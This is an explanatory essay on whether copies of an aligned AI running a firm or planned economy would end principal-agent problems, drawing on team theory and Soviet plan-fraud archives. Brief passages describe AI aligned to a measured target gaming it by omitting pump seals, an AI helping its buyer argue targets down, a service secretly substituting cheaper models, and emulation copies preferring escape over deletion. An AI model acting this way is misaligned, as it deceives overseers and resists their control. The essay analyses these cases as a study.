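# Would aligned AI managers end principal-agent problems in production hierarchies?

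## What a principal-agent problem is in a chain of production

A principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when one party, the agent, works on behalf of another, the principal, but has aims of its own and knows or does things the principal cannot see. Physicians are agents of their patients, and executives are agents of a company's owners. The same relation exists between the levels of a production hierarchy, the chain of command that runs from a planner, who sets targets and allocates resources, through managers to the people or machines that make things. Planned economies such as the Soviet Union, where the state owned most factories and ministries told them what to produce, suffered badly from these problems. Managers falsified results, held back output, hoarded materials and counted on the state to cover their losses. AI systems may come to do those managers' jobs, and developers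 could in principle train an AI to pursue only the planner's goal, but how much of the damage this would prevent depends on what caused it.

### A pump factory

Suppose a ministry is the planner for farm machinery, and one of its factories makes irrigation pumps. The ministry wants working pumps in the fields, but it can't easily count those, so it counts pumps leaving the factory gate. It gives the manager who runs the factory a plan target of 300 pumps a month. A plan target is the measured output that a manager must reach in a period. The ministry also sends the iron and copper wire to make the pumps. Workers in one shop cast the pump bodies, workers in another wind the motors, and an assembly line joins each body to a motor.

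The manager is the ministry's agent and the workers' principal. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, describes the whole Soviet economy under Stalin as a chain of such relationships, in which each official gave orders to those below and answered to someone above, up to the dictator, who answered to no one. Losses can therefore occur at any link, and solving the problem between ministry and manager does not by itself solve the one between manager and workers.

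The principal cannot see two kinds of things, which the economist Arrow (1984) named hidden action and hidden information in *The Economics of Agency*. Effort is the usual hidden action. The ministry does not watch the shop floor, so it does not see how hard anyone works. If output depended on effort alone, the ministry could work out effort from the monthly total, so Arrow adds the condition that chance must also affect output. Castings crack and the power fails, so if the factory makes only 280 pumps in a month, the cause may be low effort or bad luck.

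With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The ministry might watch everything the manager does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. Arrow's example is a decentralised socialist economy, in which production units know what they could make and the centre does not. The units have reason to conceal their full potential because a modest requirement is easier to meet. For example, the pump manager might know that the factory could make 320 pumps in an ordinary month but tell the ministry 300. Both kinds are private information, meaning facts that one party knows and another cannot easily check.

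### Why the loss needs both ingredients

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in their textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, base the subject on conflicting objectives and private information, and point out that the incentive problem disappears if either is missing. If a ministry saw every shift and knew every machine, it could write a contract demanding 320 sound pumps and specifying the work that goes into them, and the manager's preference for an easy life would make no difference. If the manager had private information but simply wanted pumps in the fields, the manager would report the true figure of 320 because it helps the ministry plan.

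Harrison sets out the temptation as a small game. The principal advances a wage *w* and expects output worth *x* in return. An agent who obeys ends up with *w*, and the principal with *x* − *w*. An agent who shirks keeps the wage and also saves effort worth *e*, so the agent has *w* + *e* and the principal is down by *w*. (The agent may also steal the advance and trade with outsiders, an option left aside here.) If the game happens once, the agent always shirks. If it repeats without end, and the principal dismisses anyone who disobeys, then obedience brings the wage in every period. Its total value is *w*/(1 − δ), where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to this one. Obedience pays when

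*w*/(1 − δ) > *w* + *e*, which is the same as δ > *e*/(*w* + *e*).

With a wage of 10 and an effort saving *e* of 2, δ has to exceed one sixth. The threat of dismissal works only if the principal finds out about the shirking, and Harrison describes the many overlapping inspectorates that Soviet leaders set up to detect it. Shared goals would make inspection unnecessary in this game. An agent who wants the output as much as the principal does gains nothing by shirking, so *e* is zero and the agent obeys without any threat.

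Harrison goes further and says that an order is necessary only because the principal wants an allocation of resources that the agent would not have chosen. That is true of orders that compel, but it overlooks orders that carry information. Team theory, an older branch of economics, is useful here. Radner (2018), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. The theory leaves out conflicts of aims and deals with the problems that remain.

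*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) works through a simple case that fits the pump factory well. This example uses Arrow's method with invented numbers. Each week the casting shop makes between 60 and 140 pump bodies, with every number equally likely, and the motor shop independently does the same with motors. The two shop heads want exactly what the ministry wants, but each knows only the count in their own shop. A body or a motor can either go to assembly or leave the factory as a spare part worth 0.3 of a pump. If it goes to assembly and there is no matching part, it is worth nothing.

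If both heads knew both counts, each would send the smaller count to assembly and release the rest as spares. The result would be worth an average of 94.7 pumps a week. Without that knowledge, Arrow proves, the best they can do is agree on a ceiling in advance, send everything up to it, and release the rest. Let *P* be the chance that a shop's output exceeds the ceiling, and *s* the value of a spare. At the best ceiling, the chance that both shops exceed it, *P* × *P*, equals the sum of *s* × *P* for the two shops. If *s* is 0.3, then *P* is 0.6 and the ceiling is 92, and the result is worth an average of 89.5 pumps a week.

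So the factory loses about five pumps a week, although nobody in it shirks or lies. Whether the heads should try to prevent this depends on what it costs to share the counts. A telephone call is enough to share a single number. Sharing the state of every furnace and every delivery may cost more than the five pumps are worth, in which case the best available arrangement includes the loss. Arrow also allows for intermediate arrangements, in which each manager sends the centre a rough signal and the centre resets the ceiling each time. Even a perfectly loyal shop head is better off with an order such as "Send no more than 92", because it reflects information from the other managers that he doesn't have.

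### The four failures and the question

Four failures recur in accounts of planned economies. Gaming is raising the measured result without serving the measure's purpose, as when the pump factory ships pumps without seals to reach 300. The ratchet effect is holding back output because good results now bring harder targets later. Laffont and Martimort list it among the defects of the Soviet bonus system. Hoarding is ordering or keeping more inputs than current work needs. The soft budget constraint is the expectation that someone else will cover losses. Roland's *Soft Budget Constraint* (2018) credits the term to the economist János Kornai.

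People tried to cure such failures by giving managers the right goals before AI existed. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Joseph Berliner on the early Soviet hope that a spirit of public service would be enough to motivate people. The leadership gradually gave up that hope during the industrialisation drive of the 1930s and came to rely mainly on money incomes. It still tried to shape what people wanted. Harrison describes schooling and media campaigns to instil the leaders' values, costly rites of entry into the party, and "boards of shame" for those who fell short. Many people did adopt some of these values, and often kept them after emigrating or after the system had fallen, but officials still distorted their reports. The Soviet record is therefore evidence about partly shared goals combined with heavy inspection and punishment, and doesn't test fully shared goals.

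If the manager of the pump factory were an AI that pursued the same goals as the ministry, which of the four failures would disappear? The bolder claim that a firm run by copies of one AI would have no agency problem at all depends on the answer.

Computing a good plan is a separate problem. The economist Oskar Lange, who defended socialist planning in the 1930s, argued in a late essay, published in 1967 after his death, that his task had become much simpler because an electronic computer could solve the equations in under a second. Laffont and Martimort cite this as a sign of how little attention he gave to incentives in the day-to-day working of the system. If the manager enters 300 when the true figure is 320, the plan will be wrong however fast the computer is.

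### Three meanings of "aligned"

People use "aligned" of an AI in at least three ways, and the pump factory would fare very differently under each.

An AI manager is aligned, in the sense relevant here, if it pursues the planner's goal. That goal is working pumps in the fields, so if 290 sound pumps serve it better than 300 leaky ones, the AI makes 290 and tells the ministry why.

An AI can instead be aligned to the measured target. If the ministry tells it to ship 300 pumps, it will ship 300, even if it has to leave out the seals. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that communicating a person's goals fully to an AI agent is far from trivial, and that agents lack the shared common sense and values that would help them interpret ambiguous instructions. A ministry that tries to build a manager aligned to its goal could easily end up with one aligned to the target,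 and it could not tell the difference in months when the two agree.

Finally, an AI can be aligned to its own user or owner. If the human manager of the factory buys an AI assistant that is faithful to its buyer, it will help argue the target down from 300 to 280, and do so better than the manager could alone. The company that supplies the AI also has interests. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that an AI inherits goals from several sources, some of them contradictory, and suggest treating it as an agent that maximises what the user pays minus what the work costs. As preliminary evidence they point to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose performance on complex engineering tasks fell after the model began to set its own thinking time and the default effort level was moved to the middle of the scale. This is evidence of how a company chooses settings, but it reveals rather little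 about the model's goals. They acknowledge that their account partly merges the agent with the firm that sells it.

The distinction may not matter much to the ministry. If the supplier runs the factory on a cheaper model than the ministry supposes, the ministry faces an ordinary hidden-action problem, and the usual remedies apply. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment by Eden Saig and colleagues on this choice. An AI service sent each task to one of three models of different quality, and the user could not see which. The researchers computed a payment scheme that would make using the best model worthwhile for the service. Under this scheme, the user paid a little for long answers, sent short ones to a costly quality check, and paid much more for those that passed. The user did 14% better than under the best of the simpler schemes. Such a scheme would be unnecessary for an AI aligned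 to the user's goal.

### Four possible causes

A failure in a production hierarchy can have any of four causes, and changing one thing at a time shows which one is responsible. If the failure goes away when a manager who shares the planner's goal takes over, it came from divergent aims. If it remains but goes away when everyone can learn at no cost what everyone else knows, it came from information that is costly to pass on, as with the five lost pumps. If it goes away when the ministry counts the pumps that work in the fields instead of those that leave the gate, it came from a bad measure. If it goes away when the ministry can make a promise that it cannot later break, it came from the ministry's commitment problem, which is its inability to keep a promise or threat that it will later prefer to drop.

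By definition, an aligned AI manager has no aims that diverge from the planner's. Whether such managers would also remove the other parts of the principal-agent problem has to be determined from evidence in each case.

Performance measures would probably remain flawed even if managers were aligned. Arrow explains that formal measures stay crude because every further term in a contract takes effort to write, understand and verify, and because superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. An aligned manager would not want to exploit the difference between pumps shipped and pumps that work. But if the ministry allocates next month's copper by pumps shipped, it will still send too little to the factory that fits the seals, unless the manager can explain the lower count and the ministry has reason to believe the explanation.

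The commitment problem is the least intuitive of the four because it can arise even when the planner has good intentions. *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari 1988) models a government that cares only about the welfare of its citizens, who are all alike. It has to raise a fixed sum by taxing savings and wages, and taxes on wages discourage work. If each unit saved grows to 1.5 units, the government's best promise is to tax savings at one third, which leaves savers with exactly what they put in and is just enough to keep them saving. Once people have saved, however, taxing their savings away entirely does no further harm to saving and allows a lower tax on wages, so a government that cares about welfare will do it. Citizens expect this and save nothing. All the revenue then has to come from wages, and everyone is worse off than if the government had been able to bind itself.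 Chari notes that the problem arises because there is more than one decision-maker. The government's preferences stay the same throughout.

The ministry is in the same position when it promises not to raise the pump target after a good month, and an aligned manager does not make that promise any easier to keep. It is less clear whether breaking the promise does harm. In Chari's model, it does harm only because each citizen looks to their own return. Citizens who cared only about the total would keep saving no matter what the government did afterwards. So when a failure comes from the planner's lack of commitment, it matters whether the promise was made to an AI that shares the planner's goal or to workers, suppliers and owners who do not.

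One failure can also have several causes at once. Suppose the pump factory is holding three months' worth of copper wire. The manager may be protecting a bonus, or the ministry may be unable to say when the next delivery will come. In the second case, even a manager with no bonus would want much of that stock.

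## A firm run by copies of one AI

The bolder claim about AI managers is that if every worker and manager in a firm were a copy of the same AI, none of them would have any reason to mislead the others. Suppose the ministry staffs the pump factory this way. One AI instance, meaning one running copy of the model with its own task and information, runs the casting shop. Another runs the motor shop, and a third manages the whole factory.

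The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a cautious version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Human organisations gain from growing, but bureaucracy and agency problems offset some of the gain. Bostrom argues that an AI system might avoid much of that loss because its modules need not have goals that differ from those of the whole system. Its secrets would also be safer, since it would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

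Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already described how an organisation might obtain such loyal parts from emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. The organisation saves the state of one emulation and studies copies of it, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software, until it has a clear picture of their loyalties. Every later copy of the saved version starts with the same loyalties. Experience might change them, so the organisation deletes each copy after a short period of work and starts a fresh one. Shulman imagines staffing an entire bureaucracy this way. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

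Shulman's own argument makes clear that copying is not enough by itself, because the copies must all care about the same outcome. An emulation that cares mainly about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted, and so would each of its copies. They have identical characters, but each wants itself to survive. Similarly, if two copies of an AI each want the highest output for its own shop, they will compete for copper.

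That outcome also has to be the one the planner wants. If the original AI is aligned to the measured target instead, all its copies will agree that the seals can be left out.

### Why copies could simply ask each other

The computer engineer Wei Dai applied the idea to the size of firms in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). He argues that companies stop growing at a certain size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. If all the workers were AGIs (AIs that can do any mental work a person can) and all tried to do what the chief executive wants, almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values would disappear. Dai lists principal-agent problems, auditing, costly signalling and trades that fail because one side won't reveal what it knows among these costs. On efficiency grounds alone, he sees no reason why copies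 of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy.

People with different aims often can't get the truth from each other by asking. Dai's example is a monopolist who would like to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them. If the monopolist asks, every buyer names a low figure. The monopolist therefore sets a single price, and some people go without the product even though they value it at more than it costs to make. Copies with the same values could just ask each other, because none of them would gain by lying.

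Incentive pay would then have no purpose. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a firm whose head allocates resources among divisions based on their managers' reports. A manager trying to maximize one division's profit may gain by sending a false report. The head could reward right decisions and dismiss managers for wrong ones, but would have to know which decisions were right. Giving every manager a share of the whole firm's profit takes no extra knowledge, but one manager's mistake then reduces everyone's pay. Groves proved that, under certain conditions, a better scheme exists. It adds to each division's profit a payment that depends only on information the head already has, and it makes accurate reports and good decisions the most profitable choice for every manager.

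Managers under this scheme behave as if they shared the head's goal. Using copies that do share it therefore brings a smaller benefit than a comparison with human managers on poorly designed pay would suggest. The firm saves the cost of running such schemes and avoids the damage where real schemes fall short of the theory.

Audits would still help catch honest mistakes, such as when a copy misreads a gauge in the casting shop and reports the wrong figure. They would no longer be needed to deter lies, because copies with a common goal have no reason to lie.

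Shared values would also remove a third problem, distorted internal prices. Suppose the pump factory sells its pumps for profit, and the heads of the motor shop and the assembly line each earn a bonus on their own division's profit. A motor costs 20 to make, there are no other costs, and if the factory sells *q* pumps, each sells for 100 − *q*. The motor shop makes the most profit by charging assembly 60 a motor. At that price, assembly makes the most profit by selling 20 pumps at 80, and the factory earns 1,200. If assembly paid only 20 a motor, it would sell 40 pumps at 60 and the factory would earn 1,600. The factory's manager could order the motor shop to sell motors at cost, but would have to ask the motor head what they cost, and the motor head would have a reason to overstate the figure. A copy that cares about the factory's total profit would report the true cost.

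In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. These copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, and Patel writes that there would be no principal-agent problem in which employees pursue something other than Google's bottom line. A much larger central copy would absorb what the others had learned. The copies would share their internal numerical states directly, which would almost eliminate miscommunication.

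Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. According to a footnote, firms may want to keep messages short and in discrete symbols, because having to compress information turns it into insight. But any compression leaves something out, so a copy at headquarters would then know less than the copy on the shop floor.

### Costs that have nothing to do with values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was summarising Dai's post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling for human-level AIs that try to do what their principals want, but he thought problems of unequal information would remain. Dai replied that getting people with different values to tell each other the truth is a separate problem from the technical one of moving information between copies, which Dai thought was much smaller.

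Shah wasn't sure that conflicting aims were the main problem in large companies. In his experience, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Even if every employee were loyal, explaining the full plan to everyone might take more effort than it was worth. Different parts of an organisation might also be good at different things.

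Dai answered that a firm of loyal managers need not explain the full plan. It could run each division almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who looks for the rare occasions when coordinating them is worthwhile. He took this model from the economist Robin Hanson. Shah objected that divisions of one firm no longer compete with outside firms, so the firm can no longer learn by seeing which companies succeed at each task. Dai suggested separate profit-and-loss accounts, which would let the firm close a division that loses money. Shah had imagined each division becoming a monopoly in its area, leaving the firm nothing to replace it with, but he wasn't confident this would happen.

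By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent costs are significantly larger than the others. Dai still had some doubt because Hanson had remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai had asked Hanson what the other factors were but received no answer. Neither Shah nor Dai offered measurements, so their agreement is a judgement by two informed people and doesn't settle how large the costs are.

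The remark comes from Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which also gives reasons to doubt that the copies' values would be easy to keep matched. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change as well, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Present-day teams of AI agents do sometimes drift from their instructions. Shulman's remedy of frequent resets would also erase useful knowledge, such as what a copy in the casting shop might learn over several months about how one furnace behaves. Merging what every copy has learned into a single mind may be hard, and Hanson points out that the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He thinks that copies of the same trained worker would coordinate a bit better, but expects this to produce somewhat larger organisations rather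 than a single one that runs everything.

Dai thinks AGIs would face less of a trade-off than emulations, because each copy could probably specialise and still keep the values of the whole. Shah had pointed out, and Dai agreed, that the argument does not seem to hold for an economy of separate AI services, each optimised for a narrow task, because principal-agent problems would probably arise between the services.

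### Two plants with one goal

Hanson's remark already applies to the casting and motor shops, which lose about five pumps a week even though their aims don't conflict. A second example, in the style of the team theory that Jacob Marschak and Radner set out in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), can be used to compare such a loss with the loss from conflicting aims.

Suppose that one plant casts pump bodies and another, some distance away, winds the motors. Local conditions such as the state of the furnaces make it best for the first plant to change its output by *s*₁ from the normal level, and for the second to change its output by *s*₂. These shocks are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The changes that the plants actually make are *a*₁ and *a*₂. A mismatch between bodies and motors is costly as well, and both managers want to minimise

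(*a*₁ − *s*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *s*₂)² + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

If the plants can't communicate, the first manager knows *s*₁ but can only expect the other plant to make its average change, which is zero. The best choice is halfway between *s*₁ and zero, so *a*₁ = *s*₁/2, and likewise *a*₂ = *s*₂/2. The first two terms then average 1/4 each and the mismatch term averages 1/2, for an expected loss of 1.

If both managers know both shocks, the best choices are *a*₁ = (2*s*₁ + *s*₂)/3 and *a*₂ = (*s*₁ + 2*s*₂)/3. Each plant misses its local ideal by a third of the gap between the shocks, and the two outputs also differ by a third of that gap. The loss is (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²/3. The squared gap averages 2, so the expected loss is 2/3.

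A connection between the plants therefore reduces the expected loss by up to 1/3. A one-way message achieves half of that reduction, so if only the first manager learns both shocks, the expected loss is 5/6.

The example can also show what shared goals contribute. *When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses self-interested division managers with losses of the same form. Suppose each manager counts only their own plant's miss and half of the mismatch. The expected total loss in each case is as follows.

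| Managers care about | Each knows only their own shock | Both know both shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Their own plant | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Both plants | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In either column, changing the managers' goals matters less than letting them know both shocks. But self-interested managers may not reach the right column by talking. If a head office set both outputs and took every report at face value, each manager would do best to overstate their shock by a third. A head office that expected this would discount the reports, and the managers would then exaggerate more. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, a greater need for coordination improves communication between managers but worsens their communication with headquarters.

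The benefit of shared goals in this example therefore depends on communication costs. Without messages, shared goals reduce the loss only from 1.11 to 1. If messages are free but self-interested managers would not believe each other at all, shared goals reduce it from 1.11 to 0.67. This second comparison is the best case for shared goals, since self-interested managers can usually convey some information. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where Shah's communication costs are low.

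Communication also matters more when the plants have to match closely. If the mismatch term counts ten times as much, the expected loss is 1.82 without messages and 0.95 with them. At that weight, each loyal manager without messages responds to only an eleventh of the local shock, so the plants nearly follow a fixed plan. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) describes the same choice in firms, which can let employees adapt to local information and invest in better communication, or hold them to an agreed plan that needs no communication.

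### Whether the losses grow with the firm

In one important case, a firm with thousands of plants doesn't lose far more through poor communication than a firm with two. Suppose each of *n* plants has to match the average output of all of them, with the mismatch penalty scaled so that two plants give the same result as before. Sharing every shock then reduces the expected loss by a fraction 2/(3*n*), which is a third for two plants but less than 1% for a hundred. Independent shocks largely cancel out, so each manager can predict the average without hearing from anyone.

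Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, proved a more general result of this kind. In their model, a resource manager allocates resources to many processes, each with its own manager who makes a local decision. If the resource manager is fully informed and the processes face independent shocks with the same distribution, telling the process managers about one another's conditions adds almost nothing to average output in a large team. This supports Dai, but the resource manager still has to hear from every process. The result also depends on how the processes are linked. If plants work in pairs and each has to match its partner, sharing information about the shocks saves a third, however many pairs there are.

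Loyal managers also have to find good rules to follow. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that simple proportional rules like *s*₁/2 are optimal when the shocks are normally distributed and the losses are quadratic. It also cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, which means researchers believe it has no quick general solution. A large team may therefore have to settle for rules that are good but not optimal.

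How easily AI copies could communicate depends partly on what kinds of knowledge can be transmitted. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will turn much of the knowledge that only people on the spot used to have into data that headquarters can store and use. As an early case, they describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain that used software at headquarters in the 1980s to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. A central office also needs only *n* connections to reach *n* managers, while linking all the managers directly to one another would take *n*(*n* − 1).

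Their model also includes an incentive argument for local control. A café manager who owns the store and the ovens has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because the manager could still profit from that knowledge if negotiations with the franchise broke down. An AI copy that shares the company's goal doesn't need that incentive. The remaining reasons for local control are mostly physical. Signals take time, so trading programs sit close to the exchange and rovers on Mars have to make their own decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that even machines can't foresee every contingency, so local agents may need authority to act when something unexpected happens.

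Shared goals don't determine who should make which decisions. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a centralised firm can adapt to local conditions better than a decentralised one, even when local managers know more and conflicts of interest are negligible. A ministry with perfectly loyal AI managers would still have to decide which choices to leave to factory managers.

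### A check from outside the firm

Honest reports are of limited use if every copy makes the same mistake. Suppose every copy in the pump factory believes farmers want larger pumps. When the copies consult each other, their truthful answers agree, which looks like confirmation, but they may all have inherited the same mistake from the original. The firm discovers the error only when the pumps fail to sell or stand unused in the fields.

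Patel accepts this limit on the automated firm, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes firms as learning at two levels. Internal planning is fast and uses information efficiently, but it can be badly wrong. Learning through bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, because a firm makes billions of decisions and finds out at the end only whether it survived. But bankruptcy reflects real success or failure, whatever the firm had predicted. Patel concludes that an AI firm would still need the discipline of profit and loss, and that it might lose touch with the market if it grew too large.

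Such a firm might respond to the check better than human firms do. Branwen argues that good companies fail to take over whole industries because they can't copy themselves, whereas an AI firm could copy a successful team exactly. But if copies of one AI ran the whole economy, as Dai considers, no rival firm would be left to show that another approach works better. The planner would need another test that doesn't depend on the copies' beliefs, such as an independent count of working pumps.

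Patel also cautions that the principal-agent problem between owners and management could get worse even as the one inside the firm disappeared. The AIs running the firm would know almost everything about it, while outside shareholders would know as little as they do now.

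## False reports of plan fulfilment in Soviet factories

At the end of each month, a Soviet factory told its ministry how much of its plan target it had met, and managers often counted goods that did not exist. Russians called these additions *pripiski*. State plans had the force of law, so a false report was a crime. A manager who shares the ministry's goals has no obvious reason to send it a false figure, so this looks like the failure that shared goals would fix most easily. The larger frauds also needed help from buyers, local officials and sometimes the leadership in Moscow, so the effect of AI managers would depend on which of the people involved they replaced.

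### What a manager gained and risked

A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200%. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a study based on Soviet court and party archives, takes these figures from Joseph Berliner, who collected evidence on managers' pay from people who had left the Soviet Union. Other members of the management team shared in the bonus, so they too had a reason to protect it. Repeated failure could bring reprimands, a transfer and lasting damage to a career.

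The bonus was all or nothing. Suppose the director of the pump factory earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus 300 rubles for reaching the target of 300 pumps. At 297 pumps the director gets no bonus, so the last three pumps are worth 100 rubles each to the director. The director can also get the bonus by making 297 pumps and reporting 300, as long as the ministry believes the report.

Punishment was usually mild. In four out of five frauds confirmed by party investigators, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post. The investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven, and Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The courts were severe when the leadership occasionally ordered a crackdown. In the 1946–47 campaign, most of those convicted went to prison, and four people were sentenced to death. Managers couldn't predict these campaigns, so the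 risk of severe punishment did little to offset the incentive of a monthly bonus.

Harrison also cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of companies. Accounting fraud was reported by 6.6% of firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 10.5% of those where it made up as much as half of executives' total pay, and 15.5% of those where it made up more. This suggests that the temptation to falsify reports is not peculiar to planned economies, and that some fraud would remain without bonuses. It doesn't prove that performance pay caused the fraud, because firms that rely heavily on it may differ in other ways.

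### What the archives contain

Harrison's evidence comes from two sets of cases. The first consists of summaries of 59 trials, which officials in the Soviet republics sent to Moscow. These were among the 160 trials that followed in the year after the government issued a secret decree against false reporting in July 1946. The second set comes from the files of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers were party members, and the files for 1943 to 1962 contain 101 cases of false plan reports. Investigators considered 88 of them proven.

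The average fraud was 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. Only ten trial summaries and 29 investigations give enough detail to calculate this. A few very large frauds raise the averages, and the median was 22% in the trials and 16% in the investigations.

These percentages describe the frauds that came to light, which were probably much larger than most. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that small exaggerations were normal and that large ones were rare because they were dangerous. Harrison compares this with research on scientists, in which 2% admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser offences such as dropping inconvenient results. If Soviet managers were similar, minor frauds were many times more common than major ones and nearly all went unrecorded, though this can't be confirmed directly from the archives. Harrison thinks that false reports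 probably didn't distort estimates of long-run Soviet growth, because a steady level of exaggeration leaves the growth rate unchanged, but that they may have distorted the figures for particular years.

### How managers covered a shortfall

Harrison sorts the party cases by what the manager did when real output fell short. Some cases fit more than one type, and another 31 lack the detail needed to classify them.

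| Type | What the manager did | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Met the target with workers, machines or land that the planner did not know about | 5 | 3% (1 case measured) |
| Borrowed output | Counted goods that the factory finished after the deadline | 21 | 7% (12 cases) |
| Simple fraud | Invented goods, or passed off bad or unfinished ones | 15 | 17% (4 cases) |
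| Joint schemes | Arranged with buyers to count goods that did not exist, or to count the same goods twice | 23 | 18% (9 cases) |

Tank factory no. 255, in the Urals city of Cheliabinsk, counted output from the following month toward the current month's plan. On 31 August 1943 it reported to Moscow that it had completed the August plan, but it did not do so until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to make. The provincial party secretary knew, but he told the director to make up the difference by 5 October instead of exposing him. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the September plan. It reached the September target on 15 October, and for those two weeks it reported no output to Moscow because it had already counted what it was making.

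Between 15 September and 15 October the factory produced a full month's quota, so it was working at the planned rate but about two weeks late. The director could have reported the delay once, at the end of August, but hid it and then had to hide it again every month until the factory caught up. The scheme probably failed because the minister for the tank industry congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories, and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to complain.

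A joint scheme could involve goods that nobody meant to deliver. In November 1960 the farms of western Ukraine were 147,000 tons short of the potatoes they owed the industrial east. The Ukrainian government let them count potatoes they promised to deliver in the spring. In the Ovruch district, local officials gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons, and the state buying office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles in total. A farm that failed to deliver had to buy its potatoes back at the shop price of 700 rubles a ton.

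In the spring there were no potatoes, so the farms paid the office 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had met their delivery plan and that the office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned profit. The farms had actually lost 720,000 rubles on nonexistent potatoes, and workers in the east went hungry.

### The Riazan meat campaign

The best-known fraud of this kind began with a request from Moscow. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed in Riazan, a farming region south-east of Moscow. The region had delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958. Its plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons, but the regional party conference pledged 75,000. Within days an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly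 from Khrushchev himself, to pledge 150,000. Aleksei Larionov, the regional party leader, agreed, and the national newspaper *Pravda* printed the pledge on its front page.

In December 1959 Riazan announced that it had delivered the 150,000 tons. The true figure was about 60,000. Central investigators later traced most of the rest to three practices:

- Agents bought 39,500 tons of meat and cattle on other markets, including shops in Moscow, for 237 million rubles. This was legal, but added no meat to the national supply.
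- Farms counted 31,200 tons of cattle that they had weighed for the state but kept in order to fatten them. They counted some of these animals twice, and others did not exist.
- At least 16,800 tons went round in a circle on paper. Consumer co-operatives received meat to sell to local people but sold it back to the farms, which delivered it again as new meat.

These amounts and the real 60,000 tons add up to 147,500 tons. The campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, shortly before his dismissal. In *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, Kometchikov describes a similar struggle for meat in the Tula region in 1959 and 1960.

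### Why buyers and supervisors joined in

The buyer was best placed to expose a false report, since a factory that expected 300 pumps could count that only 280 had arrived. But exposing the supplier would not produce the missing pumps, and it would antagonize a supplier whose goodwill the buyer would need the next month. In the joint schemes, the buyer also gained directly. The Ovruch buying office had its own plan for purchases and sales, and the false receipts fulfilled both.

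Supervisors had a similar interest, because at each level the official who should have checked the figure would look worse if it was corrected. The party secretary in Cheliabinsk was responsible for the plan across his province, so the tank factory's failure would have been partly his own. Larionov had given his word to Khrushchev, and Khrushchev had praised Riazan in public, so a correction would have made both men look worse.

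These officials also stopped people lower down from correcting the false reports. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for the meat-buying office in one Riazan district, wrote to Khrushchev and to the control commission that the farms and village shops had exchanged all the necessary papers but there was no meat. The district's party leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and a slanderer, and more than 60 local dignitaries signed a denial. Evtiukhin backed down. In October 1959 the statistical office of the Russian republic had sent two inspectors, but Larionov demanded their recall and got it.

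Fear alone probably did not hold the scheme together. Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, a similar region whose party leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was even harsher. Kirov competed with Riazan for the title of national meat champion and also bought meat to fill its quota. But it counted only 3,100 tons of cattle kept back for fattening and less than 1,000 tons of meat that existed only on paper.

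Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust. In two years, Pcheliakov replaced 40 district party leaders in a region with 42 districts, so few officials knew one another well enough to take serious risks together. In Riazan, 15 of the 18 district leaders Larionov relied on most kept their posts from 1956 to 1960. Many had already covered for one another in earlier milk frauds. Riazan's officials were loyal to Larionov and to each other, which made them better at deceiving Moscow. A comparison of two regions can't rule out other explanations, but this one goes against the idea that loyalty within an organisation always helps the planner.

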